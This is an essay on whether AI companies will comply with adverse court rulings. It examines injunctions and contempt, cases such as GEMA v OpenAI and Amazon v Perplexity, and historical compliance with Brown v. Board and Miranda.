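# Will AI Developers and Deployers Comply with Court Rulings Against Them?

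## What can a court order an AI company to do, and what counts as complying?

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine German songs and to pay damages to GEMA, the society that had sued on behalf of its artists. OpenAI also had to disclose how far it had reproduced the lyrics and what revenue it had earned from them, and it could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the ban, according to Meese (2025), *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*.

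An adverse ruling is a court decision that goes against a party and requires it to pay, stop or change something. Courts now issue such rulings against AI developers, who build or train AI systems, and deployers, who use those systems on or for other people, such as a retailer with a chatbot or a welfare office that scores claimants by algorithm. Judges have no staff who can alter a company's software, so they rely mostly on the losing party to carry out the ruling, under threat of penalties. Since the 1950s, political scientists and lawyers have studied how often losing parties comply and how often they stall, do the minimum or refuse.

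The number of lawsuits that could end in such rulings is growing. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026), a consultancy's quarterly tally, recorded 42 new AI-related lawsuits between April and June 2026, 35% more than in the previous quarter.

### How a ruling becomes an obligation

If the losing party owes only money, the winner can collect it much as any creditor would, in the last resort by having court officers seize property. An injunction orders a party to do something or stop doing it, and it works only if that party changes its conduct. A judge can grant one at the end of a case, or grant a preliminary injunction while the case is still running. To get a preliminary injunction, the plaintiff must usually show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair.

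The loser can appeal, but in US federal courts an appeal does not by itself suspend an injunction. For that the loser needs a stay, which pauses the order, usually while a higher court hears the appeal. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity went through these steps in five months. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that shops on websites for its user. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. MediaPost's *Court Temporarily Lifts Order Banning Perplexity From Amazon* reported that she also told Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stayed the order on 16 March, the day before it was due to take effect, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). The law firm Ballard Spahr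 (2026) notes that the order never took effect. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated (cancelled) it.

For those five months, Perplexity could keep doing what a federal judge had forbidden without disobeying any court. Any measure of compliance that compares court orders with company behaviour has to exclude cases like this one.

If a party ignores an order that is in force, the other side can ask the court to hold it in contempt, which means finding that it disobeyed the order. Livingston (2000), in *Disobedience and Contempt*, explains the types of contempt with examples. If a man cuts down a hundred-year-old oak on a neighbour's land after a judge forbids it, a court can use civil contempt to make him pay the neighbour for the tree. If a father defies an order to disclose where his child is, a court can use civil contempt to fine him for each day he stays silent or jail him until he talks.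 Microsoft came close to a daily penalty of $1 million in January 1998 but avoided it by settling with the Justice Department, which was suing it under antitrust law. Criminal contempt punishes the disobedience itself, and the accused gets the protections of a criminal defendant.

Judges cannot always tell whether a contempt sanction coerces or punishes. In 1994 the US Supreme Court held that fines on a striking miners' union were criminal, even though the trial judge had announced them in advance to make the union obey. Livingston complained that the ruling pushed most serious contempts into slow criminal procedure and left the winning party with a weaker way to enforce the order.

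Contempt also requires a clear order. Under Rule 65(d) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, an injunction from a US federal court must describe in reasonable detail the acts that it forbids. Music publishers asked a California court to stop Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from training future models on lyrics to any composition that the publishers owned or controlled. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, partly because the scope was too vague, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* recounts. The Munich case concerned nine named songs, which are much easier to specify in an order.

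Judges may also leave an order vague on purpose. *Rational Remedies* (2019), a study of rulings on states' international obligations, argues that judges write less precise orders when they are unsure how to bring about a change. A less precise order puts less pressure on the people who must carry it out, but lets them use their local knowledge. Compliance then falls, even though the court is not weak. A judge who has to specify changes to a language model is likely to face the same uncertainty.

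### Who has to obey

Under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and others who act "in active concert or participation" with them and know of the order. In *Harrington v. Colquitt County Board of Education* (1971), a school case from Georgia, an appeals court found that an order against every resident of the county was too broad. In *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016), the maker of a cinema-style light box won a preliminary injunction against a rival's product and began telling shops to stop selling it. The judge clarified that the maker could not do this because, according to the law firm Steptoe, it had offered no evidence that the shops were acting in concert with the rival.

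An injunction against OpenAI therefore does not bind Google. For Google it is a precedent, a decision that later courts will follow in similar cases, and must follow if it comes from a higher court in the same system. A company cannot be held in contempt for ignoring a precedent, so it can carry on until someone sues and then argue, perhaps successfully, that its own product works differently. Whether it changes before then depends on the chance of a lawsuit, the likely cost of losing and the cost of changing now. A company named in an order will probably comply much more reliably, because the judge already knows the facts, the opponent is watching, and the court can penalize it without retrying the original dispute.

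This complicates the historical evidence. Most school districts were not parties to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, and almost no police force was a party to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision that required warnings before questioning. When those institutions delayed, many of them were ignoring a ruling that showed what a court would probably do to them, but they were not yet under a court order themselves.

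### What a court can order

An order to pay money is the easiest to obey and to check. The largest sum so far in an AI copyright case came from a settlement, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after Judge William Alsup ruled against it over pirated copies. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) points out that Alsup avoided holding that training itself breaks copyright law, so the payment did not affect the company's basic training method.

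A court can also tell a company to stop or change a feature, as a Dutch court did with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Some of these orders are easy to follow. In November 2025 a judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name "Cameo", which belonged to a company that sells celebrity videos, and OpenAI renamed its feature "Characters", as Dataconomy reported.

Orders to preserve or hand over information tend to come earlier. The Munich court required figures on use and revenue. In the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the parties have fought over training data and records of millions of users' conversations. Chambers' legal guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) predicts that, early in a case, plaintiffs will find it easier to get preservation orders and narrow guardrails than a broad order to stop training.

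A deletion order goes further and requires a company to destroy data, or the models and algorithms built from that data. Deleting models is attractive as a remedy because a company that loses only the data keeps what it learned from them. Wilf-Townsend (2025) accepts that the remedy can deter, but objects that it can be grossly disproportionate, because it requires destroying a model if even a tiny part of its training data was illicit. A developer that might lose a very expensive model over a few files has a strong reason to contest such an order for as long as it can.

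Last, a court can put a company under supervision. One way is a consent decree, a settlement that the court adopts as its own order and can enforce. Another is a structural injunction, which orders reform of how a whole institution works, with the court overseeing it for years. Usually the judge appoints a monitor, a person or committee that checks and reports on compliance. A judge who has lost patience may appoint a receiver, who runs all or part of the institution in place of its managers. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported in September that Florida's attorney general had asked for an emergency halt to OpenAI's development of ChatGPT, arguing that the company could not properly regulate its own technology. No court had granted the request at that time.

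### From full compliance to defiance

*Full compliance* means doing what the order requires by the deadline, so that the conduct it targets ends. A company can fall short of this in several ways, and the lines between them are not sharp.

*Formal compliance* means doing what the words of an order require while leaving the conduct it was aimed at largely unchanged. *Compliant Subversion* (Hutt, 2017) treats this as a separate category, a grey area in which people make a court's protections unworkable without breaking any rule on its face. The Munich order could easily produce something like it. The court accepted that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, and Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer might turn to output filters, licences or retraining. A filter is the cheapest of these, and it would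 stop ChatGPT from printing the nine songs but leave the lyrics in the model, though the order covers reproduction there too. It would also hide the kind of evidence GEMA used to prove its case, which came from simple prompts such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos".

*Delay* is compliance that comes late. Some delay is lawful, as when a court grants a stay, and some is a missed deadline. Much of it falls between the two and is bargained over. *Negotiating the Federal Government's Compliance with Court Orders* (Parrillo 2019) describes how agencies, judges and plaintiffs negotiate what an agency must do and by when. A company that asks for three more months may need them, or it may want to keep earning money from the forbidden product, and the judge will often have trouble telling which.

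*Evasion* means continuing the forbidden conduct while hiding it, disguising it, or moving it somewhere the order seems not to reach, such as a subsidiary. The evader breaks the order but usually argues that it did not. *Legalistic Noncompliance* (Deacon and Litman, 2026) is named for this practice in the second Trump administration, whose lawyers, they argue, disguise disobedience with specious legal arguments. They worry that it could lead to outright refusal, or to "legalized noncompliance", in which judges themselves write rules that let them call the government compliant when it has done almost nothing.

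*Open defiance* is refusing to obey an order without pretending to comply, and it is harder to identify than it sounds. An Associated Press review published by Fortune (2026) in May covered 31 cases in which judges had found the same administration in violation of their orders, but higher courts sided with the White House in nearly half of them. A White House spokeswoman promised to keep complying with "lawful court rulings", which leaves open who decides whether a ruling is lawful.

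### Compliance and impact

Whether a party complies with a ruling is a separate question from whether the ruling changes anything. OpenAI could comply fully with the Cameo order by renaming the feature, and users kept it. A ruling can also shape products without requiring anyone to comply. The Ninth Circuit's August decision did not order Perplexity to do anything. The court reasoned that the user, not the company, "accesses" Amazon's site under the federal anti-hacking statute, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) promptly advised other firms to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. If engineers follow that advice, the ruling will have changed products across the industry.

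Researchers long treated compliance with a ruling and the ruling's impact as the same thing. *Rethinking Supreme Court power in the study of judicial impact* (Strother, 2021) traces this habit to the first studies of *Brown* and *Miranda*, which compared what the Supreme Court had ordered with what happened and reported the shortfall as the Court's lack of impact. Strother objects that some shortfall is inevitable, because the people who carry out a decision are never fully under the control of those who made it, and that a court also changes policy by settling what the law means. The old method still works reasonably well for an order against a named AI company, because the company's managers control the product, but it works badly for the company's rivals.

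### Why the evidence comes from schools, police and prisons

Courts have been ordering public institutions such as school districts to change for longer than any other kind of organisation, and researchers have studied the process. In *Little Rock School District v. Pulaski County Special School District* (2004), an Arkansas federal judge noted that the Little Rock schools had been in desegregation litigation continuously since 1956 and, as far as reported cases showed, had spent longer under federal court supervision than any other district in history. No AI company has a comparable record. The academic literature also leans towards public bodies. *Compliance*, Kapiszewski and Taylor's survey of how to measure and explain obedience to courts, covers public authorities and elected leaders, and even there finds cause and effect hard to establish.

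Some differences between a company and a school district make compliance less likely, and others make it more likely. A company works for profit, so it can weigh a penalty against what the forbidden conduct earns. By Wilf-Townsend's figures, Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, or more than $50 million a day, so the $1 million a day penalty that once worried Microsoft would be small by comparison. But the profit motive can also make a company drop a marginal feature overnight, where a school board answerable to angry voters would have held out for years. A company can also change its product for every user in one update, while a police chief has to persuade each officer.

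AI products also change faster than cases move. GEMA had tested GPT-4 and tools based on GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time of the judgment. In the *New York Times* case, which began in 2023, the docket had passed 1,300 entries by May 2026, and no trial decision was near. Wilf-Townsend thinks delay favors the companies, because judges hesitate to rule against a practice once so much investment depends on it. If that is right, courts may never issue the most disruptive orders, and we won't learn whether companies would have obeyed them.

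Courts can also see and reach less of what an AI company does than of what a school district does. Anyone can count the pupils in a classroom, but a judge cannot look at a trained model and tell what it has kept. An AI company can also train its models in another country, while a school district cannot move its classrooms abroad. In Getty Images' suit against the image-generator company Stability AI, the High Court in London had no copyright claim before it about training done outside the United Kingdom, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks these cases.

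## Why did school desegregation take more than a decade after the Supreme Court ordered it?

Seventeen states required school segregation by law when the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in *Brown* on 17 May 1954. The Court did not yet order a remedy because the justices wanted to hear more argument about what it should be. They could write detailed orders themselves, send an expert to take evidence and propose terms, or leave the work to local federal judges. At the hearing in April 1955, Chief Justice Earl Warren asked S. E. Rogers, a lawyer for South Carolina, whether his side would make an honest attempt to conform. Rogers asked him to take out the word "honest" and said his side would not send white children to Black schools.

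The NAACP, the civil rights organisation whose lawyers represented the Black families, wanted the order to say "forthwith". The Library of Congress' *With All Deliberate Speed* recounts that Warren preferred a phrase suggested by Justice Felix Frankfurter, and the Court told local judges to admit the plaintiffs to desegregated schools "with all deliberate speed". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka* (1955), known as *Brown II*, sets no date. School boards had to make a "prompt and reasonable start", but could then get more time if they showed that they needed it for reasons such as buildings, buses, staffing or district boundaries. Karst's *All Deliberate Speed* notes that this was unusual, because a court that finds state officials violating the Constitution ordinarily just orders them to stop.

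The boards were formally required to justify every delay, but somebody had to sue first, and a local judge then had to press the board for its reasons. According to a history of compliance from the University of Memphis, the ambiguous phrase "all deliberate speed" let many Southern judges avoid desegregation for years. Linda Brown, whose father gave the case its name, did not attend an integrated school until junior high. In another of the original cases, from Clarendon County, South Carolina, none of the twenty plaintiffs' children ever attended one.

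*From Brown to Busing* (2007), by Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, reports that only 3.2% of Southern school districts had any Black pupils in school with whites in 1960. By the 1963-64 school year, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal fact-finding body, counted 19.7% of districts in the eleven Southern states as having started to desegregate, compared with 92.4% in the border states, which had also segregated by law. Both groups had been under the same vaguely worded ruling for eight years, so the vagueness alone cannot explain the delay, though it helped officials who were already determined to resist.

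### How school boards put it off

Some officials planned to defy the Court before it had ruled. In December 1952 Georgia's governor, Herman Talmadge, said that if the justices banned segregation the only solution would be to abolish the public schools, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Resistance to Racial Integration*. Prince Edward County in Virginia, one of the places where the *Brown* litigation began, closed its public schools in 1959 and kept them closed for five years while most white children went to a private academy. Most boards used less obvious methods than closure, which also took public schools away from white families and left judges in little doubt about the motive.

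One reason was the pupil placement law. Virginia's gave a state board the power, previously held by local boards, to assign children to schools, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County* (1968) explains. Each child automatically returned to the same school every year unless the family applied for a different one and the state board agreed. New Kent was a rural county with one white school and one Black school, and by September 1964 no pupil had applied under this law to move from one to the other. When Black families sued in March 1965, the county's board asked the judge to dismiss the case because the families had not applied to the state board first.

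Under a placement law, each family had to seek the desegregation that the school board had a duty to carry out. The law also split a complaint about a whole school system into complaints about individual children, and officials could find a different reason to refuse each one.

Lawsuits had a similar weakness, because a school board could wait until it was sued itself, even after a suit against the board in the next county. The Nation's *'Brown v. Board of Education' Didn't End Segregation, Big Government Did* points out that few Southern lawyers would bring such a case, even if they could find a family willing to be the plaintiff. Before 1964 plaintiffs mostly sued larger districts, so a small rural board could reasonably expect not to be sued. Districts that did admit Black pupils often admitted only a handful. *Token Desegregation and Beyond* (June 1963), by the sociologist J. Kenneth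 Morland, devotes a chapter to the methods that kept integration at a token level.

In August 1965 the New Kent school board replaced pupil placement with a "freedom of choice" plan. Children entering the first and eighth grades had to choose between the two schools. Other pupils could choose each year, and those who didn't stayed where they were. In three years 115 Black pupils moved to the formerly white school, no white pupil chose the Black school, and 85% of Black pupils still attended it. Black and white families lived all over the county, and 21 school buses drove overlapping routes to keep their children apart. The board could have desegregated the schools by dividing the county in two and sending all the children in each part to the nearer school.

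The board argued that it had fully met its duty because every child could now choose a school freely. But Black families had reason to fear choosing a formerly white school. The Court quoted the Civil Rights Commission's report that in parts of the South, Black families with children in such schools had faced violence, threats and economic reprisals during the 1966-67 school year. The board had complied in form by removing the rule that separated the children, but it had kept nearly all of the separation.

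### What changed after 1964

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg tracked the share of Black children in the South who attended school with whites. By 1963-64, after almost a decade in which the courts had worked largely alone, the share was about 1%. It rose to about 32% in 1968-69, 86% in 1970-71 and 91% in 1972-73. This measure can overstate integration because it counts Black children whose schools had only a few white pupils, but it counted them the same way in 1963-64.

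Rosenberg argues that Congress and the executive achieved the desegregation that the Court could not. Until 1964, most of the people who had to carry out the Court's ruling opposed it. The Civil Rights Act of that year let the Justice Department bring desegregation suits itself, so enforcement no longer depended on families brave enough to sue. The Act also barred federal money from programmes that discriminated, a threat that became much more serious in 1965, when Congress created large grants for schools with poor pupils. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare wrote guidelines on how much desegregation a district needed to qualify, and by 1966 it had deferred or ended funding for more than 20% of Southern districts.

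New Kent fits this account well. The Supreme Court wrote that the school board adopted its plan "in order to remain eligible for federal financial aid". The board had been sued five months earlier and had responded by asking the court to dismiss the case.

Still, the timing alone does not prove that the money caused schools to desegregate. Congress also passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, which gave Black voters more influence over the officials who ran schools, and the threat of federal lawsuits was growing in the same months.

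### How far the money moved them

*Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) used the formula for the 1965 grants to separate the effect of the money from other influences. For each poor child, a district received half of what its state spent on the average pupil. Two equally poor districts in different states could therefore have quite different amounts at risk. If the money mattered, poor districts should have desegregated more, relative to richer ones, in the states that spent more.

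They tested this on 916 districts in ten states of the former Confederacy, using data for the 1966-67 school year. Each additional $100 in funding at risk per pupil, in 2007 dollars, made a district 8.4 percentage points less likely to remain at a token level of desegregation, which they defined as having under 2% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools. Having more money at risk moved districts into the next band, between 2% and 6%, but had no detectable effect above 6%.

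The comparison is valid only if high-spending states did not differ in some other way that affected poor districts more than rich ones. The researchers ran the same analysis on data from 1964, before the grants existed, and found no significant effect. This makes such a difference less likely but does not rule it out.

Cascio and colleagues estimate that each $100 of federal grant money per pupil made a district 8.4 percentage points more likely to move beyond token desegregation. At that rate, getting a typical district to do so would have taken about $1,200 per pupil, or 72% of what the average district spent per pupil in the early 1960s. The average grant was only $277, but the researchers estimate that the grants account for about 36% of the shift away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966. Alabama's governor, George Wallace, evidently took the threat to withhold funds seriously,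 because he offered state money to districts that lost federal money by refusing to desegregate.

Boards seem to have aimed for the minimum that HEW would accept. The 1966 guidelines expected a district with 4% or 5% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools to triple that share, and a district that had done nothing to make a "substantial start". For most districts this meant a target below about 10%. So the money led districts to meet HEW's low targets almost exactly.

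Districts with more grant money at risk were also less likely to be under a court order. Each $100 at risk lowered that likelihood by 6.6 percentage points in 1966 and about 10 points in 1970, though the effect had faded by 1972. By the same estimates, without the grants, courts would have had to supervise nearly 28% of the districts not already under an order in 1964 to get the same shift toward desegregation by 1966, rather than the actual 9.6%.

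Court orders also gave districts a loophole, because HEW treated any district under a final desegregation order as having complied, whatever the order required. In December 1966 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the Deep South, complained that a number of school systems had sought refuge in the federal courts for this reason, many of them without having "moved an inch". That autumn the median district under a court order had 2.5% of its Black pupils in desegregated schools, against 5.6% for the median district without one. Part of the gap must be due to the most stubborn boards ending up in court. But districts clearly benefited from an undemanding order if it spared them HEW's stricter requirements.

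These estimates cover one year and compare the effects of larger and smaller grants, so they cannot show the effect of the whole programme. The comparison relied on variation between states, which ended when the formula changed in 1967.

### Did the courts matter after all?

Critics of Rosenberg have made two different replies. One is that he looked for the effects of *Brown* in the wrong place. In *Rights at Work* (1994), Michael McCann, another political scientist, found that lawsuits helped organisers of equal pay campaigns recruit supporters and put pressure on employers, even after courts had turned against their legal claims. By analogy, *Brown* could have encouraged the protesters whose movement pushed Congress to act in 1964.

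Rosenberg had already looked for such indirect effects and found little evidence that *Brown* had inspired the movement. Michael Klarman, a legal historian, agreed that people had generally assumed this link rather than shown it, but he proposed a different one. In an article carried by the History News Network, he argued that *Brown* brought out the worst in white supremacists, and that Northerners who saw police dogs on television were appalled enough to help the civil rights cause. The historian William Chafe has suggested another link, described in a Wilson Center paper. Three of the four students who began the 1960 sit-ins at a Greensboro lunch counter had grown up in the city and attended segregated schools after 1954, and Chafe traces their anger to the South's refusal to carry out the ruling.

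If Klarman or Chafe is right, *Brown* changed the country partly because Southern officials resisted it. That may improve the Court's reputation, but it helps little in predicting when a losing party will obey. They broadly agree with Rosenberg that most of the South did not comply in the first decade.

The other reply concerns what judges did later, and it seems to me much harder for Rosenberg to answer.

 

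Some courts acted before Congress did. *Lee v. Macon County Board of Education* began as a challenge to segregation in one small Alabama county and was later used to desegregate schools across the state. *Enforcing Desegregation*, a study of the case, stresses that the court brought in the U.S. Department of Justice as a party at a time when constraints had kept the department from pursuing school desegregation. The judge did this without waiting for a statute. The case suggests that courts did not have to wait for Congress, but also that a court order worked better with the federal government behind it.

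The Supreme Court changed its approach in *Green* in 1968. It rejected New Kent County's freedom-of-choice plan and said that a school board had to produce a plan that "promises realistically to work now". Until then a board could defend its plan by pointing to what its rules allowed. After *Green* a judge had to look at the results, compare the plan with alternatives such as zoning, and keep jurisdiction over the case until state-imposed segregation was gone. A White House briefing in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Busing Background Book* called the decision the "death knell" of freedom of choice, because such plans had rarely, if ever, produced effective desegregation.

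By this time, the courts and HEW were borrowing from each other. HEW had kept its first guidelines weak to avoid conflicting with existing court orders, then moved ahead of the courts by tightening them. The Fifth Circuit adopted HEW's standards in 1966, and the Supreme Court drew on the 1968 version in *Green*. Cascio and colleagues think the guidelines gave judges a common standard and made stricter orders easier to defend politically. The credit therefore can't be cleanly divided between the courts and the executive.

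The deadline finally came in a case from Mississippi. Black parents in nine districts had sued, and in May 1969 a federal judge approved the districts' freedom-of-choice plans, according to the Mississippi Encyclopedia's *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education*. The Fifth Circuit ordered desegregation but on 28 August allowed more time. President Nixon's Justice Department supported the delay, though it had pressed for speed under his predecessor. The Supreme Court heard the case on 23 October and decided it six days later. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education* (1969) declared "all deliberate speed" no longer constitutional and told the districts to begin operating unified school systems immediately.

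*Alexander* also required a board to comply with its desegregation plan in full while the judge considered any objections or changes it proposed, and no change could take effect until the appeals court approved it. Before this, each hearing and appeal had let a board keep its schools segregated for another year.

In Rosenberg's own figures, the share of Black children in school with whites rose from 32% to 86% in the two years around this decision. The threat of losing federal funds cannot easily explain the jump, since the Nixon administration stopped enforcing the cut-offs in 1969. Earlier federal pressure had probably weakened some school boards' resistance, and HEW had already drawn up recommendations for the Mississippi districts that the appeals court was free to adopt. But Nixon, who wanted to go slowly, now had to follow the Court's timetable. Kotlowski (2005) finds that presidents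 generally preferred to keep a low profile on school desegregation and enforced it only under outside pressure, usually from the federal courts.

### When the orders ended

About half of Southern districts eventually came under a court order, and many stayed under one for decades. In the early 1990s, three Supreme Court decisions made it easier for judges to release districts from their orders. If the orders had changed what school boards and parents wanted, release should have made little difference.

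Reardon, Grewal and colleagues (2012), in *Brown Fades*, followed more than 200 medium-sized and large districts that courts released from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. Segregation rose gradually in these districts compared with districts still under orders. The rise was larger in the South, in elementary grades, and in districts where segregation had been low before release. Lutz (2005), in *Post Brown vs. the Board of Education*, had already found a gradual and moderate rise with different data.

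Judges did not choose districts for release at random, so some released districts might have become more segregated anyway. Comparing them with districts still under orders partly addresses this problem, and the agreement between two studies makes it less worrying. A released district that becomes segregated again is not disobeying a court, because it is no longer under an order. The orders seem to have kept schools desegregated without removing the pressures towards segregation, such as where families lived and which schools they preferred.

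### Money, executive backing and a deadline

The evidence on funding threats is the most precise, and it shows that school boards desegregated as little as they could while keeping the money. A funding threat produces change only up to its written threshold, so a low threshold produces little change. The evidence on deadlines is weaker because it rests mainly on timing, but the change that followed *Alexander* was far larger. Such a deadline also needed the test based on results and the rule that the losing party had to comply while it contested the order, both of which came with it.

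The effect of executive backing is harder to isolate because it contributed to both. Federal officials brought suits that families could not afford to bring, wrote the standards that judges adopted, and drew up plans that a court could impose at once. Even a reluctant administration did some of this.

An AI company facing a court order today may be in a position closer to that of a school district in 1969 or in 1955, depending on who sued. GEMA has lawyers and can check for itself whether ChatGPT still prints the lyrics. A person denied a benefit by a faulty algorithm is more like a parent in New Kent County. They may win their own case, but the agency can keep using the same system on everyone else until another person sues or a regulator steps in.

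## What did Miranda show about rules that staff can satisfy on paper?

A Black family in the South usually had to sue to make a school board obey *Brown*, but the Supreme Court gave suspects in police stations a remedy that needed no separate lawsuit. In March 1963 two Phoenix officers questioned Ernesto Miranda until he confessed, without telling him he could have a lawyer in the room. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Court overturned his conviction and set rules for all police questioning of people in custody.

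Before questioning starts, officers must tell the suspect that he may stay silent, that the prosecution can use what he says against him, that he may have a lawyer present, and that the state will provide one if he cannot pay. They must stop if he asks them to. He can waive these rights, but only knowingly and voluntarily. If the police break the rules, the judge normally bars the prosecution from using the confession in its main case.

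Excluding a statement taken in violation of Miranda is often called a self-enforcing remedy, since nobody has to appoint a monitor or calculate a fine. The defendant is already in court, usually with a lawyer who has good reason to look for a mistake, and the police lose the statement they broke the rule to get.

The Court worried about the pressure interrogators put on suspects. Drawing on police manuals, it described interrogators who cut a suspect off from family and friends, acted certain of his guilt and tricked him into talking. Its ruling left most of those tactics lawful once a suspect had waived his rights, and relied on the warnings to offset the pressure.

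### The first summer in New Haven

Yale law students had already arranged to watch interrogations in New Haven, Connecticut, when the Court decided *Miranda*. For eleven weeks in the summer of 1966, two of them were at police headquarters day and night and sat in on every interrogation. Michael Wald and colleagues published the results as *Interrogations in New Haven* (1967). Detectives questioned 118 of the 127 suspects the students saw.

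The detectives gave all four warnings to only 25 of the 118 suspects and gave 22% no warning at all. Much of this was due to ignorance of the ruling, which only one detective seemed to have read. Nobody got the full warning in June, but more than a third of suspects did in August. Near the end of the study, the department handed out cards for detectives to read from and a waiver form for suspects to sign.

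But the detectives also found ways to weaken the warnings. Some told a suspect that he could stay silent but "ought to get everything cleared up". Others recited the rights in a flat, official voice, said that the suspect had been warned, and then returned to a friendly tone to ask what had happened. If a suspect wanted a lawyer and did not know one, the detectives usually handed him a telephone book without saying more, which was enough to discourage him.

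Compliance with the rule about stopping was worse. Forty-three suspects showed some wish to end the questioning, and the detectives kept questioning 17 of them. They were more likely to continue when they needed the answers. When the crime was serious and they lacked the evidence to convict, they refused to stop in 8 of 12 cases, compared with 8 of the 26 other cases that the students could classify. The warnings improved over the summer, but compliance with this rule did not. Wald and colleagues suggest that the detectives may have begun to realise that they could give the warnings without affecting the interrogation that followed.

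The students judged that the warnings had affected the outcome in only 8 of the 81 cases they could assess. Suspects who got at least one warning were more likely to incriminate themselves than those who got none (50 of 87, against 8 of 27). The most likely reason is that detectives took care to warn the people they expected to confess, so that a judge would admit the confession. Of the 17 suspects whose interrogations the students judged most coercive, eight had received the full warning, and 11 confessed or gave other incriminating evidence.

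The students judged that 46 suspects did not want to incriminate themselves and needed the warnings to protect them, but the warnings protected only eight. Ten more tried to end the questioning after a warning, but the detectives kept questioning them and got the information they wanted.

The study covered one medium-sized city with little serious crime, in the first weeks after the ruling. The students had to guess what suspects were thinking, and they could not see what happened on the street or in the police car. The detectives knew they were being watched, though if that changed their behavior, it should have improved it. The students also interviewed 40 people whom the police had questioned in the months before and after the study. Those accounts were broadly similar to what the students had seen, but described somewhat more hostile detectives.

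Thirty years later the warnings had become routine. Richard Leo, a criminologist, studied 182 interrogations at three police departments in the San Francisco Bay Area for *Inside the Interrogation Room* (1996). He watched 122 in person and the rest on videotape. About 78% of the suspects waived their rights and talked. Those with felony records were the most likely to refuse, which suggests the warnings worked best for people who already understood them.

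A waiver does not prove that the police pressured the suspect. Some suspects think they can talk their way out, and in New Haven 26 apparently believed they were clearing themselves. Leo's sample was small and regional, and the videotapes were not a random selection. Still, his high waiver rate fits what the Yale students saw, even though ignorance was no longer an excuse.

In *Miranda's Revenge* (1996), which draws on more than 500 hours of observation, Leo argues that the *Miranda* ruling was partly responsible for a dramatic fall in violence during interrogations. He writes that American police became skilled at manipulation and deception over the same period, and he compares a modern interrogation to a confidence trick.

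### How many convictions did the rule cost?

If the warnings had offset the pressure of interrogation, fewer suspects would have confessed, and some guilty people would have gone free. The number of lost convictions is therefore an indirect test of whether the police did more than recite the warnings.

Few cases collapse because a judge throws out a confession. A study of 3,626 cases in Chicago found about one conviction lost that way. Paul Cassell, a law professor who wants to replace the *Miranda* rules, accepts such figures but thinks they measure the wrong thing, because they leave out confessions that the police never got. *Miranda's Social Costs* (Cassell 1996) estimates the loss from two numbers. The share of suspects who confessed fell after the ruling by an average of 16 percentage points in the studies he considers reliable, and he estimates that prosecutors need the confession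 to convict in 24% of confession cases. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 3.8% of cases, which he calculates as about 28,000 cases a year against violent offenders and 79,000 against property offenders.

Stephen Schulhofer, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reworked the same studies and got a figure under 1%, which he called zero for practical purposes. Cassell (1996), in *The Grand Illusion of Miranda's Defenders*, puts Schulhofer's estimate slightly higher, at 1.1%, and replies that even this would have meant 8,100 lost cases against violent offenders in 1993.

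Most of the gap has to come from the estimated fall in the confession rate. The lowest estimate in Cassell's survey of how often a confession is needed is New Haven's, at 8.2% of cases with a successful interrogation. Combined with his 16-point fall in the confession rate, that still means 1.3% of cases are lost. But if confessions are needed in 24% of cases, as Cassell estimates, a fall of about 4 points would bring the share of cases lost down to 1%.

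The argument is mainly about a handful of before-and-after studies from the 1960s. In New York County (Manhattan), the share of felony defendants with incriminating statements fell from 49.0% to 14.5%, a drop more than twice Cassell's average. Schulhofer objects that the district attorney counted statements shown to grand juries, the panels that decide whether to charge. Because *Miranda* applied to trials that had not yet begun, prosecutors had little reason to present older confessions taken without warnings. He argues that much of the fall came from prosecutors discarding confessions the police had already obtained. Cassell answers that the district attorney had written of suspects who "confessed", and that a separate 1967 survey of Manhattan precincts found incriminating statements from only 16.8% of suspects. That survey had no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't settle the matter.

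Cassell has better evidence from Pittsburgh, where the share of suspects who confessed fell from 48.5% to 32.3%, and fell further in a second sample a year later. The conviction rate did not fall, which his critics take as a sign that the lost confessions mattered little. Cassell thinks prosecutors were dropping the weakened cases before they reached court, and he points out that the share of cases in which grand juries refused to charge rose from 13.6% to 16.3%.

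The Pittsburgh figures suggest that the ruling probably had some effect on confessions at first. But all these figures come from a year or two when the police were still adjusting, and Schulhofer argues that his own estimate greatly overstates the later effect. MSU Libraries' *The Practical Consequences of the Miranda Rule*, a textbook chapter, reports that George Thomas and Leo reviewed two generations of research a decade after this exchange and found a "negligible effect" on the ability of police to get confessions. The decline from a small effect in 1967 to almost none by the 1990s is what one would expect if officers had adapted to the rule.

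### Working around the warning

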